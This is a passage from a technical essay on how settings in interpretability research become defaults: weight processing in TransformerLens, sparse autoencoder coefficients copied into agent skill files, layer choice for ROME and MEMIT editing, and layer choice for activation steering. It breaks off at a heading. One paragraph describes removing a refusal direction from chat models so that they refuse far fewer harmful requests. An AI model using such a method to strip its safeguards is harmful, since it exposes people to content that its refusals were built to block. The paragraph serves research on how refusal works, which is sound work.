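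Weight processing does not preserve the behaviour of every model. OLMo 2 normalises after each layer's computation rather than before it, so folding the normalisation weights or centring the writing weights would change what the model does. Some other models cap their logits with a smooth curve, so adding the same amount to every logit before the cap changes the output probabilities. The loader switches off the affected steps for these models and prints a warning. A researcher who uses the same line of code to compare residual norms in GPT-2 and OLMo 2 is therefore comparing a model with processed weights to one with its original weights.

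### Version 3.0 reverses the default

On 17 April 2026, TransformerLens stopped changing a model's weights unless the user asks. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes this as one consequence of a larger redesign. Earlier versions had their own implementation of a transformer, and contributors had to translate every new architecture into it. Support for new models therefore fell behind, and any difference from the model developers' code could cause bugs. The new version wraps the implementation on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and adds hooks to it. At launch, it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

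According to the migration guide, opt-in processing is the biggest behavioural change in the release. To get the old numbers, a researcher has to add one line that switches on a "compatibility mode", which applies the folding and centring after the model has loaded. TransformerLens recommends this mode for direct logit attribution and for studying residual norms, and advises against it when the results should match Hugging Face's. The mode is kept because most research code written for the old loader assumes this processing, according to the guide.

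The default has changed for new code, but the old one remains available because existing work depends on it. Two people can load GPT-2 small with TransformerLens and get residual vectors with different norms if one copies the current README and the other copies an older notebook. Either can easily switch to the other's setting, but only if they know it exists. The reversal makes more work for the maintainers, who test GPT-2 with and without processing, check the results against the old loader, and keep aliases so that old hook names still work. Larson intends to remove the old loader in the next major version, and the aliases may go with it.

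Anything trained on activations has to be used with the same model-loading settings that produced them. An SAE trained on centred residual vectors needs centred vectors as input, and a probe's cut-off may shift if the centring changes. The tutorial for SAELens, a library for training SAEs, suggests loading the model without centring the weights that write to the residual stream. Anyone who publishes an SAE or a probe should therefore record how they loaded the model as well as which layer they used.

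### A recipe for training SAEs on GPT-2 small

Training settings for SAEs spread in much the same way, but they aren't mathematically guaranteed to work on another model. One set comes from Joseph Bloom, who trained SAEs on GPT-2 small in a research programme where Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored him. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released 12 of them in February 2024, one for each layer. Bloom chose the model because interpretability researchers had already studied it heavily.

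Each SAE had an expansion factor of 32, which gave it 24,576 features. Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens of web text with a learning rate of 0.0004 (4e-4 in code), which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The L1 coefficient, λ in the SAE objective given earlier, was 0.00008 (8e-5). It sets how heavily training penalizes the use of features. Training took about three hours, compared with 20 for an SAE of 50,000 features that Bloom had trained the week before.

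Bloom at first attributed much of the improvement to "ghost gradients", an Anthropic technique for reviving dead features. Dead features never activate, so they stop learning, because training only adjusts features that contribute to the output. Ghost gradients add a second term to the objective. This term passes each dead feature's input through an exponential, which is always positive, and trains the feature to predict whatever the rest of the SAE failed to reconstruct.

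Within a day of publication, a reader found an error in the code. It applied a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, before the exponential. A dead feature's input is negative, so the ReLU always made it zero and the exponential then made it 1, which gave the feature's encoder weights no useful signal. Bloom ran further experiments and concluded that the SAEs had few dead features largely because he had also halved the number of features. A correct version did reduce dead features further. The SAEs were still usable, and Bloom left them online with the correction at the top of the post. But anyone who had copied the recipe on the first day would have copied a technique that wasn't working, along with a good result that seemed to support it.

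For another model, or another part of the same model, Bloom would keep the architecture, except perhaps the expansion factor, but he expected that the learning rate, L1 coefficient and number of training tokens would probably all need tuning. The README of his training code, *MATS SAE Training*, calls a learning rate of 4e-4 and an L1 coefficient of 8e-5 "a good bet" for GPT-2 small and adds that these values will vary for other models. The right coefficient also changes with the learning rate, according to the README, so the two need to be chosen together.

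Bloom's own results show why the coefficient needs tuning even within one model. He used the same value at every layer, and the average number of active features (L0) rose from 12 in layer 0 to 71 in layer 9. A reader, Georg Lang, suggested that this happens because activations get longer in later layers. The reconstruction error grows with the square of their length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so a fixed coefficient would encourage sparsity less strongly in later layers. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same problem in a different codebase, where two layers from a single training run had vastly different sparsity. Studies that use Bloom's 12 SAEs to test whether later layers represent more things at once need to account for the effect of the fixed coefficient.

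### From a blog post to a library

In a comment under the release post, the developer of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, announced that he had already uploaded more than 3,000 features from each layer. People could look at the texts that activated a feature, write explanations of it and have them scored, all without running code. He didn't know how to cite the work, so he labelled it "RES-JB", for "residuals by Joseph Bloom". SAELens still uses that label to identify these SAEs for download.

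Another comment shows that an SAE can perform badly when it is run in a different codebase. A reader who evaluated two of the SAEs with his own code found much worse reconstruction than Bloom had reported. Bloom then loaded one of the reader's SAEs into his code, and it also performed very badly. The second failure was due to a difference in convention, since Bloom's code subtracts a learned bias from each activation before encoding it and the reader's code did not. To use an SAE, a person therefore needs to know how to preprocess the activations as well as having the weights.

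Bloom had not planned to share the training code, but other people found it useful, and it grew into SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs (Bloom and Chanin, 2024). SAELens relies on TransformerLens's hook names to specify where in a model an SAE should read. In the library's tutorial, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the maintainers warn that the default settings may not be optimal for real SAEs. They suggest starting with the configuration of any published SAE trained with the library, such as one Bloom trained on Google's Gemma 2B.

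This is sensible advice for someone who goes on to try other values, but it also turns findings into defaults, because the configuration file doesn't show which values its author tested against alternatives. In Bloom's case, the post and the README explain which numbers to retune, but the list of values that a user would copy includes neither explanation.

The library has changed a good deal since 2024. *Refactor arch configs* (chanind, 2025), a code change proposed in April 2025, listed ghost gradients among options to delete because they were outdated or little used. Bloom's README had advised always switching them on. According to SAELens's guide to version 6, they are now gone, along with Bloom's way of initialising the decoder bias. The current tutorial labels the L1 architecture "legacy" and recommends two newer ones, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. An earlier edition, SAELens' *Training SAEs*,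 described L1 as the library's default. The current tutorial's example for training an L1 SAE uses a coefficient of 5 and a learning rate of 0.00005.

### The same numbers in instructions for agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs. People increasingly give them instruction files for specialised tasks, often called skills, which an agent reads when the task comes up. Orchestra Research's *Saelens*, an optional skill for Nous Research's agent Hermes, explains how to load, train and use SAEs.

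In 2026, its example of training an SAE on GPT-2 small still uses an L1 coefficient of 8e-5 and a learning rate of 4e-4. These values can't be explained simply by neglect of the file, because someone had updated it for version 6 of SAELens. The example uses the new settings layout, and the notes explain that ghost gradients no longer exist. Other parts of Bloom's recipe have also changed. The expansion factor is 8 instead of 32, the training text is a different dataset, and there are 100 million tokens instead of 300 million. Nous Research also publishes a Chinese version of the file with the older layout and the same two numbers, so the revision kept those values while changing the code around them.

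The file also presents them as more general than Bloom did. Its table of settings gives 5e-5 to 1e-4 as the typical range for the L1 coefficient, without specifying the model, layer or activation scaling. Much of the same text appears under another publisher's name in *Sparse Autoencoder Training* on Smithery, a site that distributes skills. An agent that reads one of these files has no reason to connect the range with a blog post about GPT-2 small.

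The tutorial's coefficient of 5 is 62,500 times as large as 8e-5. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, so the difference doesn't prove that one of them is a mistake.

### What an L1 coefficient means

Suppose part of an activation, of size f, lies along the direction of one feature, and no other feature covers it. If the SAE gives this feature strength a, the part contributes

$$(f - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

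to the objective. The first term is the remaining error and the second is the penalty. The best choice is a = f − λ/2, as long as that is positive. If f is smaller than λ/2, the best choice is to leave the feature off. The coefficient therefore sets a threshold below which a feature isn't worth using, and the threshold is in the same units as the activations. If every activation doubles in length, the coefficient has to double as well to exclude the same share of them. This is Lang's point about later layers in another form.

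The threshold also depends on whether the code sums the squared error over the activation's dimensions, as in the formula above, or averages it. Averaging divides the first term by the number of dimensions d, which raises the threshold to dλ/2. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so averaging makes the same coefficient 768 times as strong. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a recipe for one-layer models, averages the error and uses coefficients between 0.008 and 0.016.

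The table compares four combinations for 768-dimensional activations, assuming the code first rescales them to an average length of √768, or 27.7. SAELens does this when a user chooses the normalisation setting found in both the tutorial and the agent file.

| How the code combines squared errors | L1 coefficient | Smallest part worth a feature | Share of average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.00008 | 0.00004 | 0.0001% |
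| Average | 0.00008 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Average | 0.008 | 3.1 | 11% |
| Sum | 5 | 2.5 | 9% |

The coefficients in the last two rows differ by a factor of 625 but require about the same sparsity. Real features overlap, so these thresholds are only a guide to scale, but they show that nobody can judge a coefficient without knowing its loss function.

The loss function in SAELens has changed since Bloom's release. The February 2024 recipe did not rescale activations. A later update, "How we train saes replication", added that option, and its changelog entry also includes "fix mse calculation", a correction to the squared error. The early code almost certainly gave the squared error much less weight than a simple sum would, by averaging it, dividing it by the size of the activations, or both. Bloom's SAEs used between 12 and 71 of their 24,576 features on a typical token, and if the code had simply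 summed the error, a sparsity coefficient of 8e-5 would have put almost no pressure on them to be that sparse.

SAELens code from before version 6 sums the squared error over dimensions and then averages over tokens. It multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector before applying the penalty, so that the SAE can't lower the penalty by shrinking its features and lengthening its decoder vectors. It also rescales activations to an average length of √d when the normalisation setting is on.

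The SAELens guide to version 6 says the library now always weights the sparsity penalty by the length of the decoder vector and has dropped an option for normalising the error. The guide lists no change to how the error is summed. Its example of an L1 SAE uses a coefficient of 5 with rescaled activations. That value makes sense if the code still sums the error, but would make the penalty extremely severe if the code averaged it.

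8e-5 was workable for the code and model Bloom was using, but it is almost certainly far too small in the agent file. The file combines it with rescaled activations and a version of the library whose threshold for GPT-2 small would be about a millionth of an activation's length. An SAE trained this way should reconstruct activations well but be under little pressure toward sparsity, which is supposed to make the features interpretable. This prediction comes from the loss function, and a short training run that reports L0 at 8e-5 and at 5 would test it.

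An agent might notice the problem, because the file includes a target of 50 to 200 active features per token and an instruction to check it. But if the features aren't interpretable, the first remedy listed is to raise the coefficient to 1e-4, which is still 50,000 times smaller than the tutorial's value. The second is to switch to a TopK SAE that keeps exactly 50 features active, which would work because it doesn't use the coefficient. An agent that tries the remedies in order could waste a few runs before reaching the second, and one that skips the check could produce an SAE that looks excellent on reconstruction alone.

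The learning rate is harder to judge because neither document reports a comparison. The file's 4e-4 is eight times the tutorial's 5e-5, which is outside the range listed as typical in the file. The tutorial's example is a one-layer model trained on children's stories, so it isn't evidence about GPT-2 small either.

The agent file also keeps an older choice from TransformerLens. Its examples load GPT-2 small with the loader that version 3.0 deprecated, then download Bloom's SAEs. This still works and is probably the safer combination, because Bloom's code also used that loader, which centred the weights by default. If an agent replaces the deprecated loader without switching on compatibility mode, the SAE will receive uncentred activations. Both versions run without an error message.

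AI systems are also starting to write parts of the libraries. Larson is building a tool that has Claude draft the code connecting a new architecture to TransformerLens. Contributors must run this code through tests that compare its outputs with Hugging Face's, so a wrong connection should show up before anyone uses it. No equivalent test exists for a training setting in an instruction file, because the correct value depends on the model, the layer and the loss function.

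The newer SAE architectures remove some of this difficulty. BatchTopK sets the average number of active features directly, and that number means the same thing however the code scales activations or adds up errors. It is also easier to train than JumpReLU, which has helped it spread. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* argues that most practitioners avoid JumpReLU because the original version is so hard to train, often showing no sign of working for the first billion tokens. SAELens describes JumpReLU as possibly the better of the two but gives the same warning about training it. With BatchTopK, a user who doesn't choose a number of active features gets 100, whatever the model or the SAE's width.

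## Middle layers in locating and editing facts

The layer at which researchers edit facts in a language model also often comes from a settings file, but it was originally chosen through an experiment. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they call causal tracing to investigate where GPT models keep associations such as the one between the Space Needle and Seattle. They then used it to choose which layer's weights to rewrite.

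### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The Chicago and Toronto experiment described earlier replaced one city with another, whereas causal tracing damages the subject of a sentence with random noise. It uses three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
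3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one stored activation, at one layer and token position, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues measured this effect at every layer and position of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They averaged it over 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each.

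Noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. The effect at this site was the new discovery. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there.

To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, the researchers restored the outputs of one or the other instead of the whole residual stream. Restoring a single MLP output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at once. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points with the window centred on layer 17, while the attention effect reached only 1.6 points. The peak at layer 17 therefore reflects the combined effect of restoring MLP outputs in layers 13 to 22.

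Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. The pattern of results held under several other kinds of noise, including noise that matched the actual distribution of embeddings, but only when the noise was strong. None of these checks involved replacing the subject with a different real one.

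### How the peak became a setting

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, tests this account by changing a single MLP. It treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The key k\* is the vector that reaches W when the model processes the last token of the subject, and the value is what W returns. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", then rewrites W so that the key returns it:

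$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

Multiplying both sides by k\* gives Ŵk\* = v\*, as required. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text and limits how much the edit disrupts other associations.

Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL because it was at the centre of the MLP effect. They also tried ROME at every layer and at several token positions. Edits made at the subject's last token carried over to paraphrases best, with a peak at the 18th layer, so the choice of layer for GPT-2 XL had direct experimental support. In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

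ROME edits one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands with MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers. They tested MEMIT on two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. For GPT-J, they used causal tracing, with the same noise level and ten-layer windows, and chose layers 3 to 8 of 28, the range where freezing the MLPs in their corrupted state most reduced the effect of a restored activation. MEMIT makes a sixth of the required change at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's combined score was 85.8 out of 100, against 50.3 for ROME.

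The MEMIT paper compares five sets of layers. Four are inside the region with high tracing effects and one is among the late layers, where edits did considerably worse. This is good evidence against editing late layers, but it doesn't show that tracing identifies the best of the remaining layers.

The published code for ROME reads the layer to edit from a settings file for each model. EasyEdit, a widely used editing library, does the same. In the example on its documentation page, ZJUNLP's *MEMIT*, the user loads "llama-7b.yaml" and supplies questions and new answers but no layer, so the function edits whichever layers the file specifies.

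Even copying the layer number correctly takes some care. The MEMIT paper gives ROME's default for GPT-J as layer 5, while a later study by Hase and colleagues gives it as layer 6. Both numbers almost certainly refer to the same layer, counted from zero in the first paper and from one in the second.

*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reused a whole set of values to run MEMIT on GPT-J as a baseline: layers 3 to 8, the learning rate, the number of steps and the limit on the size of each change. This is reasonable when reproducing a method on its original model. For newer models, some recent papers repeat the tracing. *Moir* (2026) traced six versions of three models and edited the range with the largest total effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) followed the original tracing convention on Gemma-2-2B but also compared edits at eight candidate ranges,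 using 1,000 facts for each.

| Model (number of layers) | Layers edited | Relative depth | Method or study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (48) | 18 | 0.38 | ROME |
| GPT-J (28) | 5 | 0.18 | ROME |
| GPT-J (28) | 3–8 | 0.11–0.29 | MEMIT |
| GPT-NeoX (44) | 6–10 | 0.14–0.23 | MEMIT |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 2–8 | 0.06–0.25 | *Moir* |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | 3–10 | 0.12–0.38 | *Circuit-Diff* |

"Middle layers" is a loose name for these settings, because they all fall in the first two fifths of the network. Relative depth would not have predicted them well either. Layer 18 of GPT-2 XL is proportionally as deep as layer 10 or 11 of GPT-J, which is about twice as deep as the layer ROME uses in GPT-J.

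Later papers also state the result more strongly than the original did. Meng and colleagues reported "evidence" that facts correspond to localised computations. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says they were the first to prove it. ROME uses one preset layer for every fact, chosen from an average over many facts, but *COMPKE* (2025), a benchmark for edited models, describes it as tracing each fact to the exact layer that encodes it.

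### Changing the noise, the metric and the window

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the peak depends on the tracing method. They built 145 pairs of equal-length factual prompts so they could replace one real subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They then varied three settings on GPT-2 XL.

The corruption method had the clearest effect on the peak's height. When Zhang and Nanda used Gaussian noise and five-layer windows, the MLP effect at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject instead of adding noise, the peak hardly stood out, whichever metric they used. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

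The choice of metric affected how the measured effect was divided between tokens. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens. When they corrupted the subject with noise, this ratio was 1.74 if they measured the probability of the right answer and 0.77 if they measured the difference between two logits, so the last token had the larger total only with the first metric. When they replaced the subject instead, the same change of metric lowered the ratio from 4.33 to 1.22, which left the last token only slightly ahead.

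Wider windows made the peak more pronounced. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several layers together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original study, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers showed only a weak peak, around layer 15. The joint effect may be larger because restoring a block of layers also stops corrupted information from passing through it, or because the layers do something together that none can do alone. In the second case, the larger effect is real but comes from the group, so it is a poor guide to any single layer. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post, points out the same mismatch between tracing ten layers and editing one.

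These changes altered the peak's height and its distribution over tokens much more than its depth, but they don't establish which corruption method is right. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from another task, in which certain attention heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, these heads give almost equal attention to the two names in the sentence (0.26 and 0.21). But noise does not always exaggerate peaks. In GPT-J, replacing the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave sharper peaks than noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, measuring logit differences, and trying single layers before windows, but they don't claim that the original peak was an illusion.

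### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Zhang and Nanda compared ways to locate a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether knowing the location helps to edit the fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly, each one separately, with five-layer windows. For many of the facts, the tracing effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

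They then used ROME to give each fact a false answer, at layer 6 and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. Their main score is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Hase and colleagues found that facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, as they should be if editing works best where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at that layer and near zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

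Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer tested. Average rewrite scores were above 96% at every other layer tested, so the figure doesn't mean that layer 6 was far better than layer 13. Scores this close to the maximum could also hide a relation between tracing and editing, but tracing predicted editing success no better when Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases or on similar subjects. The result also held on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other window sizes, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise.

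Tracing was also of little help with tasks other than inserting a false answer. Hase and colleagues tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance in editing success. Even in the most favourable case, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

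Meng and colleagues reported a strong match between tracing and editing, but they compared averages over many facts. Suppose tracing locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 18, and an edit at layer 6 works equally well for both. If most facts resemble the first, the average tracing effect will peak near the best layer for editing, even though tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose the layer at which to edit it.

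### The argument from storage to editing

The reasoning behind the default has three premises:

1. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovers the answer better than restoring them elsewhere.
2. The weights of those MLPs therefore store the fact.
3. The best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

The argument for editing the middle layers has two premises. The first is that restoring activations in those layers recovers the model's answer. Measurements support this in the original settings, though Zhang and Nanda showed that the size of the effect depends on those settings. The second is that the MLP weights in those layers store the fact. The measurements don't establish this, because an activation can carry information from many earlier layers, so restoring it may recover an answer that no single MLP stores.

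Hase and colleagues reject the premise that a fact should be edited where it is stored, because edits succeed in layers where causal tracing does not place the fact. That premise could still hold if tracing doesn't find where facts are stored. Either way, a peak in the tracing results can't justify the choice of layer on its own.

Meng and colleagues also argued in the reverse direction, taking the success of edits in the middle layers as confirmation that facts are stored there. But if edits also work in many other layers, that success is weak evidence for this. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. The ROME paper similarly conjectures that any MLP in the middle layers could store a fact, but it limits this conjecture to those layers.

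Middle-layer editing can be defended without claiming that facts are stored in the middle layers. ROME writes a new vector into the residual stream at the subject's last token. For this to work, earlier layers must already have combined the subject's tokens, so that the key identifies the whole name, and later attention layers must be able to carry the new information to the end of the prompt. A layer in the early-to-middle range satisfies both conditions, whether or not the original fact was stored there. This would explain why late edits carry over poorly to other wordings even when they change the answer to the original prompt. The layer sweep on GPT-2 XL and the comparison of layer sets on GPT-J directly support editing in this range. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME does work best.

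### Where edits succeed in newer models

Under this defence, the best layer has to be determined for each model, and results since 2024 suggest that it varies. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested ROME, MEMIT and a related method on Llama-3, with up to 4,096 edits. They report that earlier layers may be better places to intervene, "contrary to previous belief".

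*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. In LLaDA, average tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across groups of layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers past the point where tracing effects declined. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a flaw specific to causal tracing is unlikely to explain the weaker correlation in Dream. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, since it concerns averages over facts. Together, the two results show that tracing can find a good layer range in one model and miss much of the usable range in another.

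The form of the knowledge may also matter. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in three forms and found that formulas and verbal descriptions peaked in earlier layers, while particular instances peaked in the middle. The paper uses these profiles to choose separate groups of layers to edit. That choice still relies on the third premise, so the tracing profiles alone can't show that the grouping is best.

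*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) accepts the criticism of tracing and proposes choosing the layer from gradients, which measure how small changes in the weights would affect the old and new answers. This could save researchers from trying every layer, but they would still need some trial edits to check the chosen layer.

Trying every layer is practical for single edits. Meng and colleagues report that one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, editing 100 facts separately at each of the 48 layers would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes, plus the time to score the results.

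## Middle layers in activation steering

Researchers who steer a model also have to choose a layer. Steering doesn't change the weights, so trying another layer usually means changing one number in a script. Even so, many researchers use the middle layers by convention. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) calls steering at the middle layer "the standard heuristic" and tests it at exactly half of the model's depth. Billa cites a paper by Turner and colleagues on GPT-2 XL and one by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet for the convention. Turner and colleagues recommend the middle layers, but the best layer in their own sweep was about an eighth of the way through the model.

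### The layers in Turner's experiments

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For instance, they ran GPT-2 XL on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient. They then added the result at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

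One activation steering paper reports tuning the layer and the coefficient and finding that the middle layers work best, "as expected from past work". That past work is two papers, one of which studies a network that solves mazes.

In their layer sweep, they added a vector for the topic of weddings at different layers of GPT-2 XL and counted how often the text that followed contained a wedding-related word. The vector already worked at the first layer. Its effect peaked at layer 6 of 48 (a relative depth of 0.13), where it succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering. The sweep didn't score whether the text made sense, so it may favour layers where a vector acts like an extra word in the prompt.

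For their other wedding experiments, Turner and colleagues used layer 16, a relative depth of 0.33. Their published examples of successful vectors include ones at layers 6, 15, 20, 23 and 24. They usually searched for good settings in layers 6 to 24, stopping at the network's halfway point, so those searches can't show that the middle is better than the second half.

"The middle layer" also doesn't specify whether the vector is taken from that layer or added there, and the two layers can differ. Turner and colleagues found that a vector for anger worked well when they took it from layer 20 and added it there. When they instead added the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, it had at most a very small effect. A vector from just before layer 2 made some completions noticeably angrier, but others were friendly. Part of the difference may be due to the size of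 the vectors, since activations in GPT-2 XL have much smaller norms in the first layers. Most later studies take the vector from the layer where they add it, so their sweeps change both layers at once.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that having to choose a layer and a coefficient makes steering harder to use than prompting. They said that good values are stable in practice, so nobody needs a new sweep for each use. This advice is convenient, but researchers who follow it reuse earlier settings, which then become defaults.

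### What the other early papers did

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) steered many layers at once. They intervened at every third layer from 8 to 29 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, and from 10 to 37 in the 13-billion version. Both ranges start a quarter of the way through the model and run almost to the end. The team chose these settings using a small set of examples that the model had generated itself.

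The vectors also differed from Turner's. For each question, Zou and colleagues ran the model once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, then used the difference between the two runs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, these vectors raised the smaller model's accuracy from 31.0% to 47.9%. Using the same vector for every question raised it only to 34.1%.

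Zou and colleagues used the middle layers for other purposes. Their lie detector adds up scores from the middle 20 layers, where they could read honesty most reliably. When they fine-tuned small additions to the 7-billion-parameter model, they restricted these to layers 10 to 18 because later layers were unstable. But reading a concept at a layer doesn't guarantee that steering works there. In one of their comparisons, the direction that classified examples most accurately had little or no effect on the model's behaviour.

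The best direct evidence for steering near the middle comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which later papers often cite as Rimsky et al. They averaged over hundreds of pairs of examples instead of relying on one. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question, answered once with the letter that shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and once with the letter that doesn't. The steering vector for layer ℓ is the difference in means:

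$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_\ell(q_i, a_i^{+}) - h_\ell(q_i, a_i^{-})\Big).$$

Here h is the activation at the answer letter, qᵢ is a question, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are its two answers. Both answers in a pair share the same question, so most of the question's effect on the activations cancels. The effect of the letters also cancels if the answer showing the behaviour is A as often as it is B.

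Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer of two Llama 2 Chat models on seven behaviours. Steering had the most effect at and around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose these layers using the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used to report the results, which would make the effects look slightly larger. Reusing the questions is less likely to have moved the peak, since all seven behaviours peaked at similar layers.

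The reuse of layer 13 began in the paper itself, when Panickssery and colleagues combined steering with system prompts in the larger model and steered at the smaller model's best layer. This probably made little difference, because the larger model's best layer is only one or two layers away. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which extends the method to the 70-billion-parameter model, repeats the layer sweep for each model size.

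Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, also computed a difference in means, but their best-known experiment has no steering layer. They found one direction per model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then removed it everywhere:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

The vector r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the formula subtracts the part of the activation that points along it. Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and token position, and chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer. The direction has to come from some layer, and later researchers cite their work as a precedent for finding the direction with a sweep. But removing a direction from every layer can't show that the middle layers are the best place to intervene.

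Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) amplified features from an SAE, including the one behind "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the bridge. Because an SAE only suits the layer it was trained on, training it fixed the layer before any steering began. Anthropic has not published how many layers the model has, so outsiders can't calculate that layer's relative depth.

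| Study | Model (number of layers) | Layers steered | Relative depth | How the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2 XL (48) | 6 | 0.13 | Best in a sweep with one vector |
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2 XL (48) | 6–24 | 0.13–0.50 | Usual range of their search |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat (32) | every third, 8–29 | 0.25–0.91 | Tuned on a small set |
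| Zou and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat (40) | every third, 10–37 | 0.25–0.93 | Tuned on a small set |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat (32) | 13 | 0.41 | Sweep over all layers |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat (40) | 14 or 15 | 0.35–0.38 | Sweep over all layers |

The best layer was not at half depth in any of the sweeps in the table. The two Llama 2 sweeps support a range of about 0.35 to 0.41 of the model's depth, but they cover only one family of models and behaviours measured with multiple-choice questions.

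### Why the middle might work

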